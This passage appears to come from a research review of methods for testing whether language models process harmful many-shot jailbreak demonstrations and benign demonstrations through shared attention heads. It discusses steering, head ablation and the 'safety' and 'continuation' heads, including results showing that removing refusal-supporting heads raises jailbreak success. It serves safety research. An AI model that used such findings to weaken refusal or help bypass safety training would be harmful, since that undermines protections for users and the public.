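Even a corrected cosine may not predict what a vector does. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted vectors for 12 tasks in six models, using eight prompt templates per task, and tested whether a vector from one template worked on another, for a total of 4,032 combinations. Once Nadaf controlled for task, the cosine between the two templates' vectors explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. Nadaf also cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour.

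Those comparisons were between vectors for the same task, so cosine may still be useful for comparing different tasks, but they are a good reason to test what each vector does. The matched demonstration sets make this practical because the responses in both sets end with a one-line summary, while only the harmful set also teaches the model to answer harmful requests. The researcher adds each vector to a neutral prompt without demonstrations and measures both behaviours.

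| Vector added | Summary after a harmless request | Compliance with a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | Checks that the method works | Measures whether benign learning weakens refusal |
| **Harmful** | Tests whether these heads carry the summary rule in harmful runs too | Tests whether they also carry harmful learning |
| **Random, equal length** | Measures the effect of any disturbance | Measures the effect of any disturbance |
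| **Style** | Measures the effect of tone and layout | Measures the effect of tone and layout |

The style vector is the difference between the model's activations on harmless prompts written in two styles, such as bulleted lists and paragraphs. If the harmful vector comes from heads found on benign tasks, and it produces the summary and also increases compliance more than the benign, random and style vectors do, those heads carry both kinds of learning. If it produces only the summary, the harmful lesson may lie in other heads, or a refusal gate may block it.

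Compliance may also be low because the injected vector is too weak. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an injected task vector acts like a single representative demonstration. One harmful demonstration is rarely enough to overcome refusal, so the vector might fail even if it encodes the right task. The researcher should therefore repeat the test on prompts with just enough harmful demonstrations to bring compliance near 50%, where a small effect can change whether the model complies.

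Adding a larger vector may have more effect regardless of what it represents. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared vectors from demonstrations with vectors from written instructions, and also added both at once. In some cases, adding one of them twice worked about as well as adding both, or better. An experiment that adds a harmful and a benign vector together needs the same control, adding one vector twice, before researchers can conclude that the two contribute different things.

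The test prompt should have the same format as the prompts that supplied the vectors. In one of Opiełka and colleagues' examples, the task was to give the opposite of "salty". An antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. A harmful vector from prompts in a different format could similarly fail to make the reply harmful because it changes the layout instead.

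Researchers usually try several layers and strengths and report the best result. Nadaf tried at least eight strengths at each layer. With 32 layers, that makes at least 256 settings, and the best one can look impressive by luck, so the random and style vectors need the same search. An even safer method is to choose each vector's setting on one group of requests and report its score on another.

A harmful answer is also much longer than the single-word outputs in most of this research. When Todd and colleagues tested longer completions, they added the vector again at each new token. Doing the same here makes the vector more likely to affect the whole answer, but also more likely to make the text incoherent, so coherence needs a separate score.

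### A direction that transferred but didn't steer

Liu and colleagues provide a good example of why this test matters. Their behavioural experiments had found that harmful documents produced misaligned answers mainly when the prompt told the model to continue the pattern. They looked for a matching pattern in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, and calculated a direction for the interaction between content and framing:

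$$d = (\text{harmful, continue} - \text{harmful, neutral}) - (\text{safe, continue} - \text{safe, neutral})$$

Each term stands for the model's activations in that condition. The subtractions remove anything that harmful content adds under both framings and anything that the instruction to continue adds to both kinds of content, leaving what is specific to the combination of harmful content and the instruction to continue.

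They calculated the direction at layer 12 of 24 from financial advice and half the test questions, then measured how strongly the same interaction appeared along it on the other half. The direction scored 24.7 on financial advice (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 39.7) and also 24.7 on advice about extreme sports (11.0 to 38.3). It scored higher than all 100 random directions in both subjects, and it was almost at right angles to a direction for harmful content alone.

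The transfer from finance to sports is the strongest part of this evidence, since it makes financial vocabulary an unlikely explanation. Beating random directions is weaker evidence, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has little to do with any real difference between prompts, and almost any direction fitted to such a difference would beat it. A stricter control would repeatedly shuffle the four condition labels, recalculate the direction, and count how often it does as well as the original.

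Liu and colleagues then tested whether the direction influenced behaviour by subtracting it while the model answered financial prompts with the instruction to continue. If the direction caused misalignment, this should have made the answers safer. Without subtraction, 20.3% of answers were misaligned, compared with 12.5%, 12.5% and 18.8% at three increasing strengths. The table compares the greatest strength with the controls.

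| Direction subtracted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| **None** | 20.3% |
| **Content-by-framing interaction** | 18.8% |
| **Harmful content** | 6.2% |
| **Style** | 18.8% |
| **Random directions** | 6% to 22% |

Adding the direction didn't increase misalignment either. The misalignment rate fell to 9.4% on prompts with the instruction to continue and stayed at 0% on neutral prompts. Liu and colleagues therefore call the direction a correlate of the harmful condition and make no causal claim.

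The failed steering test doesn't rule out a modest effect. The exact percentages all match counts out of 64, and if each condition had 64 answers, the fall from 20.3% to 12.5% would be a difference of five answers. The test also doesn't rule out a causal role for other components, or for the same direction at another layer. But without it, a direction that transferred between subjects and beat 100 controls could easily have been mistaken for a mechanism of harmful learning.

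### Activation drift as harmful demonstrations accumulate

Chen and colleagues found that as harmful demonstrations accumulate, a harmful request's activations drift across a plane from the harmful side to the benign side. This drift is closely related to a task vector because it is the change that the demonstrations make to the final token's activations.

The paper reports no run with benign demonstrations. It uses benign prompts only to draw the plane, which shows the two directions in which a collection of isolated harmful and benign prompts varied most. The drift therefore shows a gradual change, but we can't tell from it whether the cause is harmful content, length or the growing number of answered requests.

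Style is another possible cause. In Chen and colleagues' demonstrations, every harmful question starts with the same three words and every answer is in bullet points. The plane may reflect phrasing as well as harm, since collections of harmful and benign prompts tend to differ in both.

To make the missing comparison, a researcher would run the same harmful request after harmful demonstrations, matched benign ones and neutral filler, for each number of demonstrations, and plot all three on the same plane. If the benign demonstrations produced as much drift as the harmful ones, the drift would reflect something general about long dialogues. If, in addition, only the harmful ones raised compliance, the drift couldn't explain the jailbreak. A much larger drift with harmful demonstrations would be evidence that their content matters, but not that different heads process it.

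Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning, in which reading the demonstrations acts like training on them. With a single symbol for each gradient, their main equation is

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\,J(x)\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $\Delta Z(x)$ is the shift in the activation for request $x$, $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The gradient $g_i$ describes how the training loss on demonstration $i$ responds to small changes in the weights, and $J(x)$ describes how the activation responds to them.

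Earlier research showed that the effect of a prompt on part of a transformer can be written as a change to its weights. Chen and colleagues base their equation on the large assumption that this change points in the same direction as a training step on the demonstrations. They define the new activation as the one such a step would produce, then approximate it for a small step. The approximation is standard calculus, but the equation can't serve as evidence for a link between reading the demonstrations and training on them, because the definition already assumes that link.

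The equation also doesn't predict the most important feature of the drift, which is that it grows with the number of demonstrations. Because of the factor $1/N$, the equation averages the effects of the demonstrations instead of adding them, so 16 similar demonstrations should move the activation about as far as one. To explain why longer attacks are stronger, the account needs a step size that grows with the number of demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues don't derive one.

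They also tested a defence based on this account, adding a single refused harmful request after the attacker's final request to push the activations back. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an attack with 32 demonstrations succeeded 4.2% of the time with the refusal in this position, compared with 58.0% when the refusal came at the start of the prompt. The defence barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests, so the model isn't just repeating the refusal.

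But the result doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so text after the attacker's request can't change the activations at the request. It can affect only later positions, including the one where the reply begins. A recent example of refusal could restore a refusal gate at that position without anything like a training step.

Researchers could test implicit fine-tuning directly by training a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and comparing the resulting shift in activations with the shift from putting the demonstrations in the prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison. Running it on matched harmful and benign demonstrations, with the same baselines and noise corrections as for task vectors, would show whether in-context learning resembles fine-tuning equally closely for both.

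## Removing attention heads and scoring both kinds of task

Adding a task vector can change a model's behaviour through heads that the model wouldn't normally use. Head ablation tests more directly which heads the model depends on, because the researcher switches some off and measures what the model can no longer do. To compare harmful and benign in-context learning, the researcher finds the heads that matter for each, switches off one set at a time, and scores both kinds of learning each time.

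### The procedure

1. Split the demonstrations and test requests into a training portion, for finding heads, and a held-out portion, for measuring their effects.
2. On the training portion, rank all heads by their effect on harmful learning, then rank them again by their effect on benign learning. Use the same ranking method both times.
3. Take the same number of heads from the top of each ranking, such as 20.
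4. On the held-out portion, ablate each set and score harmful compliance, the benign rule (such as ending with a one-line summary) and fluency.
5. Repeat step 4 with at least 20 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer as the set under test.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so some will seem important by chance. Using one set of prompts to choose heads and another to test them helps identify these, because their apparent effects should shrink on the held-out prompts.

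Ablating heads one at a time is the most direct way to rank them, but it requires running every training prompt once per head. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) first selected candidate heads using measures that need less compute, then ablated only those. Of the three measures they tried, the change in the size of a head's output worked best. Attention patterns were less helpful because jailbreak text drew attention away from the harmful request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused.

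Fluency needs its own score because a search for influential heads can easily find ones whose removal just breaks the model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Its classifier had a separate class for "model scrambles", such as endless repetition. The paper's own search method, which adds heads gradually and then prunes them, succeeded in 38 of 42 settings. A method that optimised the classifier's score more aggressively succeeded in 23, and 12 of its 19 failures were scrambles.

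Damaging a chat model can make it refuse even when its text stays fluent. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied an attack that starts the model's reply with an agreeable phrase. Replacing the residual stream at the start of the reply with an average from harmful prompts brought refusal back to 100%, but so did an average from benign prompts, so the effect didn't depend on the prompts being harmful. Removing heads could also reduce compliance just by disturbing the model, and removing random sets of heads shows how much of the drop to expect from that disturbance.

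Random heads from the same layers can still be a weak control if they do very little. In another experiment, Kwon blocked attention to the agreeable phrase and compared this with blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens. The equivalent control here would use random heads whose outputs are about as large as those of the heads under test.

### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. It is simple, but zero may be far from anything the head normally produces. Suppose a head's output in some direction averages 5 and always stays between 4.8 and 5.2. Changing the prompt moves the output at most 0.2 from its average, yet zeroing the head shifts the residual stream by about 5. Later layers then receive an input unlike those in training, and performance may fall even if the head carries no information about the task.

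Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. In the example, this keeps the constant 5 and removes only the variation.

The choice of reference prompts is critical when a head's output is replaced with an average. If a researcher averages the head's output over harmful demonstrations and substitutes that average in a harmful run, the information about the task stays in place. The head will then seem unimportant because the ablation removed almost nothing relevant. Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from this kind of average, taken over prompts that demonstrate one task. An average over a mixture of harmful and benign runs would still contain some information about each kind of task. Neutral filler in the same chat format and of the same length is a safer reference, and tests of both kinds of task should use it.

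Running both mean and zero ablation is a useful check that takes little extra work. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* used mean ablation and found that its conclusions also held with zero ablation. If only zero ablation produces an effect, the cause may be the unusual input it gives to later layers.

### Compensation by other heads

A head can matter and still seem unimportant when removed, because another head does the same job or later heads change their output in response. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* cites earlier findings that models can lose most of their attention heads with little damage.

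Compensation is a particular problem when it differs between the two tasks. If harmful and benign learning both use a certain head, but only the benign task has a backup for it, removing the head would damage only harmful learning. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the head specialises in harm.

Removing larger and larger sets of heads can reveal whether backup heads compensate for the ones removed. If benign learning persists after the removal of 10 heads but fails after the removal of 40, while removing matched random sets does little damage, the smaller ablation probably left backups in place. Another test is to save the outputs of all later heads from an intact run and hold them at those values during the ablation. If the log-odds of success fall by 1.0 with the later heads held fixed but by only 0.3 when their outputs can change, the later heads are making up for much of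 the loss. The researcher should run this test on both tasks before comparing them.

### Checking that the ablation took effect

A programming error can also make heads look unimportant. If the code changes a copy of a head's output instead of the original, the ablation does nothing and the scores stay exactly the same. During text generation, models store and reuse information about earlier tokens, so an ablation that starts after the model has stored this information leaves some of the head's influence in place.

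Kwon tested the code before looking at any behaviour. An intervention designed to change nothing had to reproduce the original output bit for bit. Other tests checked that the code blocked only the intended connections, worked correctly with stored information, and could produce a known change in behaviour. A researcher ablating heads should also read back each ablated head's output at several positions, including newly generated tokens, and confirm that it equals zero or the chosen average.

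### Single and double dissociation

The numbers in this table are invented. They are drops in the log-odds of success on held-out prompts, and both tasks start at 60%.

| Heads removed | Drop on harmful task | Drop on benign task |
|---|---|---|
| **Found on harmful task** | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| **Found on benign task** | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| **Random, matched** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing the harmful-task heads lowers harmful compliance from 60% to about 23%, but performance on the benign task falls only to about 53%. On its own, this is a single dissociation, in which an ablation damages one task and largely spares the other. It fits separate mechanisms, but also a single mechanism if harmful learning is easier to disrupt. A jailbreak has to overcome refusal, so a small loss of signal from the demonstrations might stop it while leaving the benign task mostly intact.

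The second row makes fragility an unlikely explanation. Removing the benign-task heads lowers benign performance to about 25% but harmful compliance only to about 50%. If harmful learning were just more fragile, this ablation should also have reduced it more than benign learning. Together, the two rows form a double dissociation, with an interaction of $(1.6 - 0.3) - (0.4 - 1.5) = 2.4$.

Removing random heads provides a baseline for judging the smaller effects. Removing benign-task heads lowers the log-odds of compliance by 0.4, which is 0.2 more than removing random heads does. With 784 outputs per cell, the standard error of that difference is about 0.1 if the outputs are independent, and about 0.14 if the clustering calculated earlier for 20 outputs per demonstration set applies, so the difference could be due to chance. The drop of 0.4 would also be unremarkable if several of the random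 sets produced one as large.

A double dissociation doesn't show that the two sets of heads differ because one task is harmful. Two harmless rules, such as ending with a summary and starting with a fixed word, may also depend on different heads. As with the other tests, the researcher should run the same analysis on several pairs of benign tasks, including a task that overrides a habit, such as classification with flipped labels. If their interactions are also around 2.4, the result for the harmful task is no different from what benign tasks produce.

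### A shared core with a refusal process

A refusal gate would produce a different pattern. To see it, the researcher separates heads that rank highly on both tasks from those that rank highly on only one, and heads that support compliance from those that support refusal. These numbers are also invented.

| Heads removed | Drop on harmful task | Drop on benign task |
|---|---|---|
| **Found on both tasks** | 1.3 | 1.4 |
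| **Harmful task only, supporting compliance** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Harmful task only, supporting refusal** | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| **Benign task only** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Random, matched** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both kinds of learning need the heads found on both tasks. Some heads found only on the harmful task support compliance, perhaps by helping the demonstrations weaken refusal. Others support refusal, so removing them makes the model comply more often, which is why the drop in compliance is negative. Removing the heads found only on the benign task has little more effect than removing random heads, so there is no double dissociation.

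Ranking heads by effect size, regardless of direction, would hide this pattern. If the effects were additive, removing both groups of harmful-only heads together would change the log-odds of compliance by only 0.2, and the researcher might conclude that neither group mattered.

The researcher should also ablate the heads that support refusal and those that support compliance on prompts without demonstrations. If removing the refusal heads makes the model comply with more harmful requests, those heads help it refuse in general, not just under many-shot attacks. If removing the compliance heads lowers the log-odds of compliance equally with and without demonstrations, they probably have little to do with in-context learning.

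### Heads that copy false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, ran an early version of this design with false demonstrations in place of harmful ones. They gave GPT-J and other models text classification examples whose labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way. Accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, the divergence occurred between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset.

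One hypothesis is that late attention heads look back at wrong labels in the prompt and copy them. Zeroing all of GPT-J's attention heads after layer 16 raised its accuracy on prompts with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, while zeroing the multilayer perceptrons in those layers raised it only to 38.0%. In GPT-NeoX, however, zeroing the late heads lowered this accuracy from 45.2% to 44.4%.

To choose which heads to remove, they used a toy task in which the model sorts names into categories such as animals and sports. They gave a head a high score if it attended to the labels of earlier examples in the new item's category, and a low score if it attended to other labels. They then zeroed GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, and tested the model on 14 other datasets.

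Removing the selected heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, with only a small loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads had little effect. Halawi and colleagues selected the heads on a toy task and saw the effect on real datasets, which is good evidence that the selection wasn't just luck.

But the random control was noisy. In a variant with half the labels wrong, removing the chosen heads narrowed the gap by 15.1% on average, while removing random heads widened it by 16.5%. If removing five random heads can change the gap that much, one random set isn't enough to judge an effect of 15%.

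Halawi and colleagues conclude that models often process benign and harmful behaviour differently. Their ablation is a single dissociation, because they never removed heads found on correct demonstrations. Accuracy with correct labels is also a weak measure of benign learning, because a model that learned nothing from the examples could still classify many texts correctly from what it already knew. Labels with no natural connection to the task would be a better test, because the model could learn them only from the prompt.

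### Induction heads and function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* removed two kinds of attention head and scored the effects on two measures of in-context learning, both benign. It covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It identified function-vector heads on 26 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, using 100 prompts per task and removing up to 20% of a model's heads.

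In the first ablations, removing induction heads hurt accuracy on tasks with ten demonstrations more than removing random heads did. But induction heads and function-vector heads are hard to separate with a simple cutoff. Few heads were in the top 2% for both types, yet a typical function-vector head ranked higher as an induction head than 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing many induction heads therefore also removed some function-vector heads.

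The paper repeated the experiment without removing any head that ranked in the top 2% of the other type. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in performance. A harmful-benign comparison needs the same precaution. If the 21st head on the benign list is also the 5th on the harmful list, the two sets may seem separate only because of the cutoff the researcher chose.

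The result reversed on a measure that Olsson and colleagues had used to study induction heads, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of ordinary text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew.

This is close to a double dissociation, even though both measures have been called in-context learning. So a double dissociation between a harmful and a benign task wouldn't by itself show that harm caused the split. If a researcher measured harmful learning by compliance after 64 demonstrations and benign learning by how well the model predicts ordinary text, the two could easily depend on different heads for reasons unrelated to harm.

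### Continuation and safety heads in a jailbreak

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that writes an agreeable opening for the model's reply. They used path patching to find attention heads involved in the attack, then removed the ten strongest one at a time by zeroing them. They called a head a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often without it, and a safety head if the attack succeeded more often.

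The table shows how often the attack succeeded on three collections of harmful requests after they removed three heads of each type from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat.

| Heads removed | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| **Continuation** | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| **Safety** | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| **Random** | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

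Removing continuation heads lowered the success rate by 4.8, 6 and 14 percentage points. The effects are more alike in log-odds, at about 0.41, 0.34 and 0.56, so much of the apparent difference comes from the starting rates. The figures for random heads are averages over three groups, which is better than relying on one. Deng and colleagues say these heads were randomly selected but don't mention matching them by layer.

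Classifying the heads by their effects on the same three collections probably makes the chosen heads look somewhat stronger than they are. The model also wrote at most 32 tokens per response, so a reply that started to help and then turned into a refusal could count as a success.

Deng and colleagues didn't score benign learning in the ablation. They used harmless prompts to test whether the model could still recognise harm, and measured general knowledge and instruction following only when they tested a defence based on the heads. If the continuation heads serve a general drive to continue text, as their theory predicts, removing them should also weaken some benign tasks, but they didn't test this.

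The tests of the defence show why benign scores need a random control too. The defence amplified both types of head in separate runs and used the difference to steer the model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this lowered the instruction-following score from 72.5 to 61.6. The same procedure with random heads lowered it to 65.1, so about two-thirds of the loss did not depend on the choice of heads.

Safety heads may also have different functions in different models, so removing them could interfere with recognising harm in one model and with refusing in another. When Deng and colleagues zeroed these heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the share of harmful requests that the model recognised as harmful fell from 89.0% to 51.5%. In the Qwen model, the share stayed at 97.1%.

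### A jailbreak ablation that scored harmless prompts

An appendix by Gautam and colleagues comes closer to scoring both kinds of task. They searched for heads that support compliance with jailbreaks, using one set of prompts to choose the heads and another to test them. Before ablation, the model complied with 74% of the held-out jailbreak prompts. Removing the chosen heads lowered this rate considerably, and removing those chosen by the change in output size lowered it the most.

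They then removed the same heads while the model answered harmless requests. The model's behaviour stayed near its original level, so the heads weren't needed for every kind of answer, and removing them hadn't simply made the model refuse everything.

Scaling the output of the same kind of heads to 0.5, 1.5 or 2 times its normal size was much less reliable than removing the heads, producing weak and inconsistent effects. A researcher who only scales heads down could therefore miss ones that matter when removed completely.

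The harmless prompts tested instruction following and contained no demonstrations. Chat models already follow instructions well, so the score may have been close to its ceiling. The appendix also has no ablation of heads found on benign prompts. Its results are good evidence for a single dissociation between jailbreak compliance and ordinary instruction following, but they don't test whether harmful and benign in-context learning use different heads.

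### The search for a compact refusal mechanism

A refusal gate, if one exists, may not be controlled by just a few heads. Kwon studied small models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found no single component or direction that controlled refusal cleanly. A probe that used the model's whole activation predicted refusal better than any one direction did, which suggests that the decision is spread across many dimensions. In SmolLM2, a small model from another family, however, a single direction was enough.

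This is consistent with the safety heads that Deng and colleagues found. Removing three of them roughly doubled the attack's success on AdvBench, but the attack still failed on 66% of requests. Much of the model's resistance must therefore have come from elsewhere. A search limited to the top 20 heads could miss most of a distributed refusal process, so failing to find a compact set of refusal heads is weak evidence against a refusal gate.

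Kwon's attention experiment is also relevant to whether the continuation process is specific to harm. Blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the agreeable opening raised refusal from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention elsewhere. In the base version of the model, which had no safety training, the same intervention lowered the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%.

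Safety training can't explain an effect that is already present in the base model. Kwon concludes that the attack mostly exploits a general tendency to continue the preceding text. This suggests that models continue harmful and benign text using shared mechanisms, at least when the attacker writes the start of the reply. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on earlier demonstrations instead, so testing whether the same is true there would require repeating the base-model comparison with demonstrations.

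### The specificity gap

Even if removing one set of heads damages both harmful and benign learning, the two may not share a learning mechanism, because the model could need those heads for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows how serious this problem is.

They studied five models and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these selections. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples of every task.

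Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, and let $k$ be the number of tasks. The specificity gap for task A is

$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

The gap measures how much more a task's score falls when you remove its own circuit than when you remove another task's circuit. A gap near zero means the circuit isn't specific to its task. The same formula works with log-odds. In the double-dissociation example, the gap is $1.6 - 0.4 = 1.2$ for the harmful task and $1.5 - 0.3 = 1.2$ for the benign one.

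Li and Subramani used two automated methods to estimate importance. EAP-IG uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to approximate the effect of patching a component. RelP replaces the gradients with a score that it passes backwards through the layers. They applied both methods to whole components (attention heads and multilayer perceptrons) and to individual neurons inside the multilayer perceptrons. The table shows the average specificity gap and the median share of an example's important units that belonged to the task's circuit.

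| Units | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, RelP | Share in circuit, EAP-IG | Share in circuit, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole components** | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| **Neurons** | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The same whole attention heads and multilayer perceptrons mattered from one example to the next, and on most tasks removing them did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of each. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Testing only whether a circuit was necessary for its own task would not have shown this.

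The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they covered only a small part of what mattered on each example. The John and Mary task was also an exception to this specificity, because removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on that task.

If removing the same heads lowers scores on both the harmful and the benign task, that is only weak evidence that the model learns both through one mechanism. Addition and science questions also share components, but few people would say that a model learns them from demonstrations in the same way. The researcher should add a third task that needs no demonstrations, such as simple arithmetic. If removing the shared heads damages harmful and benign learning but leaves arithmetic intact, those heads are much better candidates for a common learning mechanism.

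The whole-component result may exaggerate the problem for experiments that remove only heads. In the Gemma 2 models, multilayer perceptrons made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are multilayer perceptrons. A circuit with 10% of the components has about 23, so removing it could take out most of the multilayer perceptrons, and it would be surprising if the model could still perform any task.

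Li and Subramani also looked at the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B under EAP-IG. Only 3 were attention heads. One sent most of its attention to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens on every task. These heads seem to have general roles, but there were few of them, so specificity gaps for heads alone could well be larger than 0.7 points.

Removing a whole attention head can also cause the opposite error, making two separate processes look like one. A single head can carry several kinds of information in different directions of its output, and removing it would damage all of them. The much larger gaps for neurons show that the size of the unit can change the conclusion.

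### What an overlap count can show

Counting the heads two sets share is easier than ablating them, but the count should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 20 heads from a model with 1,024 would share about 0.4 on average ($20 \times 20 / 1{,}024$). If both sets come from the same eight layers, which contain 256 heads, the average rises to about 1.6. Sharing five heads would be about 13 times the chance level on the first calculation and three times on the second. The second calculation is fairer because many tasks rely on heads in the middle layers.

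The ranking method can affect overlap more than the task does. Li and Subramani, who measured overlap in the same way as Hanna and colleagues, found an overlap of only 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. If a researcher found the harmful-task heads with one method and took the benign-task heads from a paper that used another, the overlap would probably be low even if both tasks used the same mechanism.

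Overlap well above chance also doesn't show what the shared heads do. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* found significant overlap between the sets of heads whose removal produced different types of aphasia, such as Broca's (fragmented speech with broken grammar) and Wernicke's (fluent speech that makes little sense). If removing two overlapping sets has such different results, the difference must come from the heads they don't share, or from how those heads act in combination with the shared ones.

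The paper's search removed attention heads until the model showed the target behaviour, then restored heads for as long as the behaviour remained. Restoring any one of the heads that were still removed was enough to lose the behaviour, according to the classifier. Every head in this final set, including the shared ones, therefore had to be removed to produce the behaviour, but removing the shared heads alone might have had no visible effect.

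Removing the shared heads and the heads unique to each set separately, as in the shared-core example, would answer this question. Li and Subramani did this for pairs of tasks. Removing the shared components caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Removing the components unique to a task mostly hurt other tasks at least as much as that task, so a component found for only one task wasn't necessarily specific to it. For addition, however, removing the unique components eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

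Low overlap is also hard to interpret, because different heads can do the same job, as results from Adler and colleagues and from Merullo and colleagues showed. To check for this problem, the researcher can repeat the ranking on two halves of the benign data. If the two resulting sets also share few heads, the low overlap between harmful and benign heads is more likely to come from the ranking method than from a difference between harmful and benign tasks.
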